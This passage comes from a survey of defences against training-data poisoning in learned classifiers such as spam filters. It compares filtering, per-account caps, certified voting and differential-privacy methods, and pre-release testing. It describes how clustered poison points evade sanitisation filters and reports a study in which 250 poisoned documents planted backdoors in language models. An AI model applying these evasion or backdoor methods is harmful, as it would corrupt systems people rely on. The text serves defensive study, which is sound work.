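An operator can try to remove poison points before the classifier trains on them, but it is hard to tell an attack from an unusual but honest submission. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker may also remove examples of the new kinds of email or malware that retraining is meant to teach the classifier about.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a filter called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, alongside their attacks on SpamBayes. It tests each new email by training on it:

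1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the operator's existing mail, half of it spam.
2. Train one copy of SpamBayes on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second copy gets wrong.
4. Do this for five independent samples, and reject the new email if the average harm is too great.

A single email has a measurable effect when there are only 20 other messages in training. Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on emails from seven versions of the dictionary attack, which tries to get all legitimate email blocked. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two figures rejects every dictionary email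 and none of the ordinary spam.

This is good evidence that RONI detects one class-level attack, but weaker evidence that it accepts non-attack mail. If RONI wrongly rejected 2% of ordinary spam, a sample of 120 would contain no mistakes about 9% of the time. The researchers also didn't test it on new ham. A genuine newsletter that shares many words with spam might look harmful, because training on it as ham would make the small test filter miss some spam.

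RONI could not distinguish ordinary spam from the emails used in the focused attack, which is meant to block one expected message. Because that message has not been sent yet, RONI detects almost none of the harm unless some of the 50 validation messages contain the same distinctive words.

Suciu and colleagues point out that RONI can also miss poison points that do harm only in combination, because it judges examples one at a time. Their StingRay attack exploits this by leaving out any poison point that does noticeable damage by itself.

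They also designed a version of RONI for instance-level attacks. It starts from a known mistake, such as a malicious app that the detector passed. The operator trains many classifiers on small subsets of the data that lead them to classify the app correctly, adds one suspect example to each subset, and counts how often the classification changes. This could help an investigator, but only after someone notices the mistake, and it still tests examples one at a time.

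An older defence, called micromodels, trains separate classifiers on successive periods of data and has them vote on which examples look suspicious. It relies on attacks being short enough to leave most periods clean. A spammer who submits a few poisoned examples every week would contaminate most of the classifiers.

### Testing all of one contributor's data together

An attacker who needs hundreds of individually harmless examples may send them from a few accounts. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes testing all the data from each source as a group. A source can be a device, a user account or a firmware version, as long as the attacker can't forge the record of where the data came from.

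The operator trains the classifier with and without each source's data and compares the results on a trusted test set. If the classifier does better without a source's data, the operator discards all of that data. This takes one comparison per source, while RONI needs at least one per example.

An operator with no trusted data can use half of each source's examples for training and half for testing. To judge a source, the operator must remove its examples from both halves. Baracaldo and colleagues show why in a small simulation. Removing the poison from training moved the classifier's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the test half still contained the attacker's mislabelled points. When those points were removed too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

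Their main experiments used trusted data. In one, malicious devices supplied 200 of 1,000 training points, which lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Filtering by source began to help once the operator had 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it removed nearly all of the attack's effect. An improved version of RONI did poorly with the same trusted data. Checking 280 examples for every 1,000 that arrive would take a lot of work, although an operator could reuse the trusted set while it stayed representative.

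When each device contributed 100 examples, the method stopped helping once the attacker controlled half of the devices. It can also lower accuracy when little of the data is poisoned. In a test with 50 examples per device and 10% of the devices compromised, accuracy was 85.8% with no filter and 83.4% with filtering by source. One likely reason is that the rule discards a source if the classifier does even slightly better without it, which will sometimes happen by chance with an honest source.

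The attackers in these tests wanted to lower overall accuracy, so the results concern class-level attacks. Grouping might expose a focused attack if the attacker's emails together worsened the classification of some trusted mail, but an attack on a target with unusual content could leave that classification unchanged. Opening a new account for every few messages would also undo the benefit of grouping. Grouping harms some honest users more than others. If somebody writes in a language that the trusted set doesn't cover, grouping could discard everything they submit, whereas RONI would discard only some of their messages.

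### Filters that check where an example lies

Retraining for every email or account takes time. Many filters instead compare each example with a fixed rule. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe such a filter by its feasible set F, the set of examples it lets into training. Write x for an example's list of features, y for its label, and μ_y for the centroid, or mean, of the class with that label. Four common filters are:

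Norm: F = {(x, y) : ‖x‖ ≤ R}

Distance to centroid: F = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ}

Slab: F = {(x, y) : |(μ_spam − μ_ham) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ}

Labelling oracle: F = {(x, y) : ‖x‖ ≤ R and y = g(x)}

The norm filter rejects extreme inputs, such as an email containing a whole dictionary. The centroid filter rejects examples that are unlike the rest of their class in any respect. The slab filter measures only differences along the line between the two centroids, so it ignores anything unrelated to the difference between spam and ham. With a labelling oracle, the user supplies only the input x, and a person or program g supplies the label.

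Suppose each email has two features: how much it reads like an advertisement and how much French it contains. The spam centroid is (2, 0) and the ham centroid is (−2, 0). A French business letter at (−2, 5) is 5 units from the ham centroid, but its Slab score is 0. A legitimate sales newsletter at (1, 0) is 3 units from the ham centroid, but its Slab score is 4 × 3 = 12. With a threshold of 4, the centroid filter rejects the letter and accepts the newsletter. With a threshold of 7, Slab accepts the letter and rejects the newsletter.

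Slab therefore keeps honest mail that is unusual in irrelevant ways and discards mail that resembles the other class, including many of the examples a classifier most needs. If the spam filter wrongly blocks the newsletter and its reader clicks "not spam", Slab may discard the correction.

### Which filters can stop an online attack

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analyse these filters for a logistic regression classifier that updates after each example. In their semi-online attack, the attacker knows the filter and the data, can insert poison points anywhere in the stream, and aims to produce a particular set of final weights.

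Each update adds a multiple of x to the weights if the label is spam, and subtracts a multiple of x if it is ham. A filter that accepts small examples pointing from the current weights towards the attacker's weights allows rapid poisoning, because each poison point removes at least a fixed share of the remaining distance. If the share is 10%, 44 points remove 99% of the distance. But if every example the filter accepts pushes the weights away from the attacker's goal, no number of poison points can reach it.

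The norm filter always allows rapid poisoning, because it accepts examples with small norm in every direction. Lowering the norm limit R only slows the attacker. Once R is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of poison points needed, but also rejects honest data.

The centroid and Slab filters allow rapid poisoning if they are loose enough to accept an input whose features are all zero, under either label. In the example, both centroids are at a distance of 2 from the zero input, so a centroid threshold of 4 is too loose. The zero input has a Slab score of 8, so a Slab threshold of 7 excludes it. Slab then accepts an input labeled spam only if its first feature is at least 0.25, and one labeled ham only if its first feature is at most −0.25. Training on either kind of input raises the first weight, so the attacker can't lower that weight to make the classifier treat advertisements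 as ham.

The attacker can still do damage in the direction that Slab ignores. A spam message at (0.25, 5) passes, and enough such messages would teach the classifier that French is a sign of spam. Wang and colleagues' proof rules out certain final weights, but not every harmful classifier. It offers even less protection against an instance-level attacker, who needs only one wrong answer, whatever weights produce it. Wang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

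A labelling oracle has similar limits. Suppose a straight boundary separates spam from ham perfectly and the oracle always labels correctly. The attacker can't reverse the classifier, because every correctly labelled example pushes the weights towards the right side. But the theorem shows that the attacker can turn the weights by almost 90 degrees, using correctly labelled examples close to the boundary. A classifier that is 80 degrees off misclassifies 44% of inputs if they are spread evenly in all directions.

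An oracle helps against users who send false reports, and it discards no honest submissions, though it may mislabel unfamiliar ones. It doesn't stop clean-label poison, such as the apps that Suciu and colleagues got past VirusTotal.

### Why harder problems favour the attacker

Honest examples that arrive after the poison can repair the model. Wang and colleagues show with two cases that the speed of repair depends on the learning problem. Both cases use the norm filter, the weakest filter, and allow one poison point for every ten honest examples.

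In the easy problem, the only inputs are 1 and −1, and the label is the input's sign. The classifier can learn the whole rule from any one honest example. Apart from a possible mistake on the first example, the attacker can't cause more errors than there are poison points, which limits the error rate on honest examples to 10%.

The hard problem has 10,000 features. Each honest example contains only one of them, but a poison point can contain all 10,000. At the start of training, ten honest examples move the average weight by 0.0005 in the right direction, while one poison point can move every weight by 0.005 in the wrong direction. With more than 99% probability, the attacker can make the classifier misclassify at least half of the first million honest examples.

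A spam filter that learns a weight for each word is closer to the hard problem. Most emails contain a few hundred of the many thousands of words in use, while a dictionary-attack email contains nearly all of them.

Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and Slab filters on four data sets: breast cancer records with 9 features, IMDB film reviews reduced to 100 features, and two sets of small images with 784 features. They set the centroids using clean data that the attacker could not alter. In the semi-online tests, the attacker tried to reverse the classifier completely with 80 to 200 poison points at the end of the stream.

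The slab filter was the strongest and the norm filter the weakest. The slab filter could prevent the reversal even when its threshold was loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of honest examples. The thresholds at which attacks began to work didn't always match the theory, partly because a strict filter also slows an attack it can't prevent.

In the fully online tests, the attacker tried to cause errors throughout a stream of 400 or 1,000 examples. The attacker supplied 10% of the examples, at random positions, and could not see future data. Slab again did best on every data set. The attack did the least damage on the breast cancer records and the most on the film reviews. With a weak filter, it caused more errors on the reviews than there were poison points.

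The error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of honest examples. Stricter filters discarded too much of what the classifier needed to learn, and looser ones let the attacker make progress faster. Even a well-tuned filter of this kind may therefore reject 10% to 30% of honest submissions.

### Attacks that pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, judge Slab and similar filters much less favourably. They designed three attacks that keep every poison point inside the feasible set. These are class-level attacks because they raise the classifier's overall error. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam collection and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets.

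The attacks got past three other filters besides the centroid and Slab filters. The first rejects examples far from their nearest neighbours. The second rejects examples that a trained model fits badly. The third uses singular-value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a data set, and rejects examples that don't follow them.

Koh and colleagues' attack gets past these filters by placing many poison points close together. The points are then each other's nearest neighbours, a model trained on them fits them well, and a large enough cluster becomes one of the main patterns in the data. Deleting near-duplicates might weaken the attack, but it would also delete legitimate bulk mail, such as receipts and notifications, which consists largely of near-duplicates.

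The two groups of researchers tested Slab under different conditions:

| | Wang and colleagues | Koh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One update per example | The model fits the whole data set |
| Data used to set up the filter | Clean examples only | Training data that already contains the poison |
| Poison points | 80 to 200 at the end, or 10% of the stream | 3% |
| Examples the filter discards | Varied from none to most | 5% of each class |
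| Attacker's aim | Reverse the weights, or cause errors throughout the stream | Raise the final model's error rate |

A cluster of poison points has time to take full effect when a classifier trains on the whole data set, but an online classifier takes only one training step on each point. One of Koh's attacks had little effect when Wang and colleagues adapted it to an online classifier.

Clean initialisation can matter even more. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a combination of the centroid and Slab filters on handwritten 1s and 7s, with poison equal to 30% of the honest data. None of their attacks pushed the error rate above 4% when the filter used the true centroids, but the rate reached 40% when it computed the centroids from the poisoned data. The attacker had moved one centroid, which rotated the line that Slab relies on, and could then place poison points far outside the original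 feasible set. With 5% poison or less, the classifier was safe in both cases.

On the IMDB film reviews, however, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error rate from 12% to 23% with 3% poison, even though the filter knew the true centroids. Wang and colleagues' version of the data had 100 features, whereas theirs had a separate feature for each of 89,527 words. Most of these words are weak evidence of whether a review is favourable, so Slab does little to limit how the attacker uses them, as with the French words in the example. The less favourable result is therefore more likely for a filter that learns from individual words.

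None of these experiments tests an instance-level attack. Such an attack is likely to pass the filters even more easily, because its poison points are often slightly altered ordinary members of their class.

### Searching for poison with verified examples

The filters described so far look for examples that are harmful or abnormal. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for examples that resemble known poison. Its method is meant for clean-label attacks on images, including the instance-level attacks that RONI and similar filters miss.

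The operator first has experts examine a few training examples and mark each as clean or poisoned. A neural network, trained in advance on a separate collection of photographs, turns every image into a list of features. SAGE then gives each remaining image i a score between 0 and 1:

score(i) = Σ g(j) e^(s · sim(i, j)) / Σ e^(s · sim(i, j))

Both sums run over the verified images j. The value g(j) is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim(i, j) measures how similar the two images' features are, up to a maximum of 1. The constant s, which the network learns in advance, sets how strongly the closest matches dominate the score. SAGE discards an image if its score is at least 0.5.

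In the standard test, experts had verified 22 CIFAR-10 images, of which 20 were clean (two from each of the ten classes) and two were poisoned. Suppose s is 13 and a new image has a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean images. SAGE discards it only if its similarity to both poisoned images is at least 0.68. The two poisoned images can outweigh the 20 clean ones because the similarity is in the exponent.

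Han and colleagues tested SAGE against feature collision, Bullseye polytope and gradient matching. Each attack used 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and reduced the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to at most 5%. It discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the discarded images were unpoisoned, or about 0.5% to 1% of all unpoisoned images.

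EPIC, a filter that needs no verified examples, also stopped most of the attacks, but discarded 18% to 40% of the training set. Deep k-NN rejects an image if its label differs from that of most images similar to it. It discarded fewer than 1% of the images. Although it missed most of the poison points, it usually kept the success rate at 10% or below, so an instance-level attack can evidently fail even if much of the poison remains.

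Accuracy fell by about five percentage points when the network trained from random weights on data that SAGE had cleaned. SAGE had removed 2% of the images, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by about five points with Deep k-NN, which had removed only about 0.5%. The cause may be a difference in training.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet. It found about half of the poison points and lowered the success rate of Bullseye polytope from 30% to 10%, or from six successes in 20 attempts to two. It also reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10 from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

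The main difficulty with SAGE is finding the first two poison points. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who never makes mistakes has to inspect 200 random images on average to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of such images, and at that rate the search would take over 1,400 inspections on average. SAGE is more practical after an incident, when investigators already have some of the attacker's submissions.

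SAGE's results also depend on how the clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 legitimate images and needed about five verified poison points to find most of the other poison points. Han and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about SAGE and make their poison points less alike. They also tested only photographs, so it is unclear how well SAGE would work on email or software.

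### When honest data changes

A filter set up on last year's data discards more honest submissions over time, because honest users change what they send. Suppose that ham messages' positions along Slab's line follow a bell curve and that the threshold initially keeps 90% of them. If the average position shifts by one standard deviation, the filter discards 26% of ham instead of 10%, and if it shifts by two, the filter discards 64%. The classifier then can't learn from much of the new mail, so its mistakes persist.

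The centroid filter is vulnerable to a wider range of changes than Slab because it also reacts to new topics and languages unrelated to spam. A norm filter may be the least affected, because it measures only an example's size, but it also offers the least protection. RONI and filtering by source depend on old validation messages, so they can misclassify a useful new example as harmful. SAGE would need new verified examples whenever a new kind of honest submission appeared.

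Recomputing the centroids from recent submissions is the obvious remedy, but it gives up the clean initialisation that made Slab effective and lets an attacker move the filter step by step, as in Kloft and Laskov's attack on a detector with a running mean. An operator could limit the risk by updating the centroids only from examples that a trusted person has checked. This takes labour, and the checked sample has to include enough unusual submissions to keep the filter from rejecting them.

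Operators can't rely on automatic drift alarms alone to distinguish poisoning from honest changes in the data. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests a widely used drift detector, EDDM, on a network traffic classifier. When the attacker flipped training labels, the alarms showed no clear overlap with the poisoned examples. An operator who tightened the filter after every alarm could therefore reject honest data while the attack continued unnoticed.

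Attackers can also target the drift detector, which raises an alarm when incoming data changes. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used with those classifiers. An operator who relies on both has to test them together, because testing the classifier alone doesn't show how the detector will respond.

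## Limiting how much any contributor can change the model

Filters fail when poisoned submissions look like honest ones. An operator can instead limit how much any one person or example can change the model. These limits apply to honest users and attackers alike, so the operator doesn't have to recognise which submissions are poisoned.

### Caps, weights and sampling

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. The operator can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give each example less weight as the user submits more. He also advises against giving too much weight to the mistakes users report.

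Suppose a spam filter retrains on 100,000 reports and uses at most 10 from each account. An attacker needs 100 accounts to supply 1% of the data and 1,000 accounts to supply 10%. The cap therefore makes large class-level attacks harder, but it does little against an instance-level attack that needs only ten poison points, because one account can supply them. It also does not limit the attacks on SpamBayes, where the attacker only sent email and the victims labelled it. To limit those, the operator would have to count examples per sender, but sender addresses are easy to change.

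Decaying weights limit an account's influence more gradually. The operator might count an account's first report in full, the second as a half, the third as a third, and so on. Ten reports from one account then count as 2.9 full reports, and a hundred count as 5.2. If the total weight of all reports is 100,000, an attacker who wants 1% of it needs 342 accounts that send ten reports each, or 193 that send a hundred each. If each report instead counted half as much as the one before, an account's total weight would stay below 2, and the attacker would need more than 500 accounts however many reports each one sent.

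Sampling can have a similar effect. If the operator repeatedly draws an account at random and then picks one of its reports, the attacker's expected share of the training data equals their share of the accounts.

All these rules discard or discount the work of honest people who report a lot. Suppose 100 keen users send 500 reports each and 9,900 others send five each. A cap of 10 reports per account discards 49,000 of the 99,500 honest reports. If an attacker sends 10 reports from each of 100 accounts, the cap raises the attacker's share of the data from 1.0% to 1.9%. The cap still helps, because without it a single account could send all 1,000 reports or far more. But the lost reports may be the best ones, if the keen users are volunteer moderators or security staff. The operator could raise the cap for accounts with a good record, but that would make those accounts more attractive to steal.

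Bursztein warns that limiting how often each account or IP address can probe a classifier encourages attackers to create fake accounts and use hijacked computers for their addresses. He considers the widespread use of such limits a major reason for the busy black market in both. Capping the training data accepted from each account or address creates the same incentive. Stolen accounts are probably harder to exclude than new ones because they have an honest history. Strict limits per address would also hurt people who share one, such as office staff.

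### Guarantees for a single prediction

A cap limits how much poison enters the training data, but whatever gets in can still affect the model's predictions. Some training methods come with a certificate, a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by voting. A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each training example to one of k groups. The operator trains a separate classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote on every new input. The rule must depend only on the example itself, because if it assigned examples by order of arrival, one extra example could move all the later ones into different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so the operator sorts each group's examples and fixes the random seeds.

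Suppose 100 classifiers vote on an email, with 60 votes for ham and 40 for spam. A poison point enters one group, so it can change at most one vote, and each changed vote narrows the gap by two. After nine poison points the result is at worst 51 to 49, and the email still arrives. A tenth can produce a tie, which the filter settles by a fixed rule. An eleventh can get the email blocked even if ties count as ham. In general, the prediction survives

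(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

poison points, rounded down, after subtracting one from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it can affect both the group that the old version was in and the group that the new version joins.

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the rule and sends every poison point to a different group. The operator doesn't need clean data to calculate it. If the training data already contain nine poison points and the vote is 60 to 40, removing those points would not change the prediction.

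An operator could also combine voting with a limit per user by hashing the account name instead of the example. All of an account's submissions would then go to the same group, and the certificate would be stated as a number of accounts instead of a number of poison points. Levine and Feizi don't test this version.

The table shows their results. The last column gives the number of training examples that can be added or removed while the method is still certified to classify half of the test images correctly.

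| Data | Training images | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The certified number of changes can never exceed half the number of classifiers, so certifying against many changes requires many groups. But with more groups, each classifier has less training data. With 3,000 groups, each MNIST classifier had about 20 images and was right half the time, although the vote was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 groups to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certified number of changes.

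The defense greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90%. The certificate covers nine poison images, only 0.018% of the training set, while the gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 1%. An attack with more than nine poison images may still fail, but the certificate no longer guarantees that for half of the test images.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only from its own group. With 1,000 classifiers, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 89.02%, and half of the test images were still classified correctly with 392 false labels. This version would suit a system whose users dispute verdicts on content from a trusted source, but not a spam filter, because spammers also write the messages.

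Certificates for single predictions also limit class-level attacks. Levine and Feizi allow the attacker to choose different poison points for each test image, whereas a class-level attacker has to use one set for all images. If half of the test images are classified correctly and certified against nine changes, no set of nine changes can push accuracy below 50%. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained without poison.

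Later work gets larger certificates from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers according to a fixed plan. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one poison point is always enough to change a vote. If changing any vote took at least three false labels, for instance, the attacker would need three times as many in total. In its tests with very wide neural networks, a few robust classifiers gave stronger guarantees than a very large number of weak ones, and splitting the data sometimes hid how robust a single network was.

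Other researchers certify ordinary training without a vote. Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the exact number of poison points needed to change one prediction of a linear classifier is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They use groups of training data to calculate a number of poison points below which the attack must fail. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on how far an attack can move a given model during training. Its certificates are always valid, but it may fail to certify a prediction that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids such failures by solving the attacker's problem exactly.

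### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training that was developed to protect the people in the training data. It also limits poisoning, because it limits how much any one example can affect the result. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two data sets X and X′ that differ in one example, and any set B of possible outcomes,

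P(outcome in B, trained on X) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in B, trained on X′) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one example can change the model. Suppose δ is 0, ε is 0.1, and a model trained on clean data has a 10% chance of calling a certain email spam. Each poison point can multiply that chance by at most e^0.1, so after R poison points the chance is at most 0.1 × e^(0.1R). This limit stays below 50% for up to 16 poison points. If ε is 1, it stays below 50% for only one.

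The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD. At each step, the operator picks a random batch, shortens ("clips") any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise before updating the weights. In spam filters, clipping weakens the dictionary attack much more than the focused attack. If a filter has one weight per word and is equally wrong about both emails, a dictionary email of 90,000 different words has a gradient 20 times as long as that of an ordinary email of 225 different words. Clipping to the ordinary email's gradient length reduces the dictionary email's effect on each word's weight to a twentieth. A focused email is of ordinary length, so clipping doesn't change its gradient and only the noise protects the target.

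The guarantee concerns the probability of each prediction over many random training runs, so to certify a prediction, the operator has to train many models and estimate how often each label comes up. The noise usually lowers accuracy, and the certificate weakens with each additional pass through the data. The calculations are also easy to get wrong. The 2026 paper found that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD had not fully accounted for the larger combined effect of several poison points. Its method gives stronger certificates than the earlier one on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and can also cover attackers who alter the input at prediction time.

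### Guarantees for the average

Steinhardt and colleagues calculate how much damage any attack could do to a classifier whose operator first filters the data. Their guarantee covers the average loss over all inputs. With D for the honest data, F for the feasible set and s for the number of poison points as a share of the honest data, the average loss is at most about

average loss(w; D) + s × (largest loss(w; x, y) for any example (x, y) in F)

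for any weights w that the operator cares to try. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the honest and poisoned data together, so that total can't be higher than it would be with w. With w, the attacker can do no better than to put every poison point where the loss is largest. The loss on honest data is only part of the total, so it must be below the limit too. The operator searches for the w that gives the lowest limit.

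For example, if some w has an average loss of 0.02 on honest data and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in the feasible set, poison equal to 30% of the honest data can't raise the average loss above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. With the hinge loss, which the paper uses, every misclassified input has a loss of at least 1, so at most 8% of inputs can be misclassified.

The limit assumes that future inputs resemble the honest training data, which is often untrue of spam, and that the filter does not discard honest examples the classifier needs. With 30% poison and a filter that knew the true centroids, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error rate of at most 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and at most 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. All the attacks they tried produced error rates well below these limits.

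A limit on average error does little to protect a single target. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison point per target against a very similar classifier of dogs and fish. They didn't use the centroid or Slab filter, which might have rejected a "dog" with a fish's features. But a certificate of at most 10% error could still hold with one picture misclassified.

### Guarantees for models that keep learning

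Most certificates cover a single training run, but an attacker who keeps submitting will eventually exceed any limit on the number of poison points. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attacker's time instead. The earliness of an attack is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from its first poison point to its last. The paper assumes that the attacker can submit any number of poison points but can't backdate them. The second assumption is realistic if the operator records when each submission arrives.

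The temporal aggregation defence trains one classifier per period and takes a vote among the latest k classifiers. Suppose each classifier is trained on one month's data, and the latest 24 vote 18 to 6 that a message is ham. An attack that began within the last five months can change at most five votes, however many poison points the attacker sent, so ham still wins by at least 13 to 11. If each classifier were trained on three months of data, a single month of poison could change three votes.

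Wang and Feizi tested this on the task of sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines into 41 news categories. A classifier trained on only the latest month had 54.09% accuracy, and accuracy was only slightly lower with 24 monthly classifiers. For what the researchers call a sizable share of the headlines, the prediction was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months at any point in the two years. The method adds little training because the operator trains one new classifier per period and keeps the old ones.

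The same vote slows learning from honest submissions. If a new kind of spam appears and all the older classifiers classify it as ham, 13 monthly classifiers have to learn to recognise it before they can outvote the other 11. Weekly classifiers would shorten the delay to about three months, but also the protection. In the headlines, some old data lost their value quickly. A classifier trained on the latest month recognised 59% of world news, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest twelve months. On travel, the longer period was better, at 62% compared with 52%. Temporal aggregation also offers little protection against an attacker who submits a few poison points every month for two years, because they could affect all 24 classifiers.

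Bose and colleagues obtain their worst-case limits for models that update after each example in a different way. They give each possible state of the model a number λ(w) and look for a constant B such that, whatever the attacker submits next,

loss(w) + expected λ(next w) − λ(w) ≤ B

Adding these inequalities over many steps cancels all the λ terms except the first and the last. Dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible, so the long-run average loss can't exceed B. The loss can be the error on any set of inputs the attacker cares about, although the image tests used overall error.

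Operators can use the certificate to choose settings before they see the real data. Bose and colleagues chose the learning rate and regulariser using pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then used those settings for 1 and 7. Poorly chosen settings again left the model more vulnerable when they tested a small model trained on people's ratings of how helpful a chatbot's answers are.

This certificate describes an average over time, as does the limit of ν/(1 − ν) on how far an attacker can move a running mean. A filter with an average error rate of 5% over a year could fail completely for 18 days, more than enough time to block one bid, and work perfectly for the rest. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* has the same limitation, because its guarantees cover the total error a model accumulates over all stages of learning. Of these methods for data that changes over time,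 only temporal aggregation certifies individual predictions.

### Whether to count poison points or measure their share

A cap can be a fixed number, such as ten examples per account, or a share of the data, such as 0.1% per group. A 0.1% cap allows 100 poison points in a data set of 100,000 and 10,000 in a data set of 10 million. If an attack needs a fixed number of poison points, a percentage cap therefore gives less protection as the data set grows.

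The best evidence that a poisoning attack needs a fixed number of examples, rather than a fixed share of the training data, comes from an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size tested. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but they also learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the extra text. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack worked.

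They found nearly the same when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poison points gave a success rate above 80%, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the formula that best fitted their fine-tuning results, the number needed barely grows with the size of the data set, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of that size. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poison points needed from 20 to 90.

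For a classifier that learns from users, the study is a good reason not to rely on percentages alone. With a cap of ten examples per account, an attacker needs 25 accounts to submit 250 poison points, whatever the size of the service. But the study doesn't show that 250 submissions could poison a spam filter. It tested only backdoors, not attacks on an unaltered email or a whole class.

In SpamBayes, whether an attack is better measured by its number of emails or by their share of the archive depends on the targeted word. Suppose an archive has equal numbers of spam and ham emails, and a word appears in h ham emails and no spam. To make the word neutral, the attacker has to make it as common in spam as in ham, which takes slightly more than h emails if h is a small part of the archive. If the word appears in 1% of ham, the attacker needs ten times as many emails when the archive grows tenfold.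 If it is the name of a small supplier that appears in 20 ham emails however large the archive gets, about 20 attack emails are enough.

In this example, the attack's success depends on the number of poison points relative to the number of honest examples that contradict them. The poison's share of the training data is therefore a reasonable measure for most class-level attacks, but the number of poison points is more informative for an instance-level attack on an unusual target. Neural networks may not follow this rule as closely, since Schwarzschild and colleagues got inconsistent results with training sets of different sizes.

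*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes more generally that if the most data-efficient learner needs n honest examples to classify a given input correctly, then the most poison points any learner can withstand in a data set of N examples is proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with that learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

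More data can therefore strengthen an operator's protection for common inputs. The 1,200 MNIST classifiers learned from about 50 images each. With ten times as many images, the operator could train 12,000 such classifiers, and the certificates could grow about tenfold. An unusual target benefits less. If only one honest email in 10,000 is relevant to it, each classifier needs roughly 10,000 emails to get one relevant example. An archive of 100,000 emails could then withstand only about ten poison points, and adding more unrelated mail wouldn't raise that number.

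## Testing the retrained model and repairing it

Filters and caps let some poison through, but an operator can limit the damage by testing each retrained model before release. These tests examine the model's behavior, so they can work even if nobody can tell which submissions were poisoned.

### Checks between retraining and release

Bursztein recommends building a golden dataset, a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new model must classify accurately before release. He also suggests three ways to compare each new model with the previous one. In a dark launch, both models classify the same live traffic, but only the old model's decisions take effect. In backtesting, the operator runs the new model on past traffic. In an A/B test, the new model makes the decisions for a fraction of users, and the operator compares the results with everyone else's.

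Backtesting can mislead an operator who treats user reports as correct labels. Suppose spammers have marked 1,000 of their own emails as "not spam". A poisoned filter that lets those emails through matches the false reports, so it scores better than the old filter. A golden dataset has the same weakness unless a trusted person checks its labels. A dark launch needs no labels, but it shows only that the models disagree, not which one is right. An A/B test can measure real complaints, but some users suffer the damage first.

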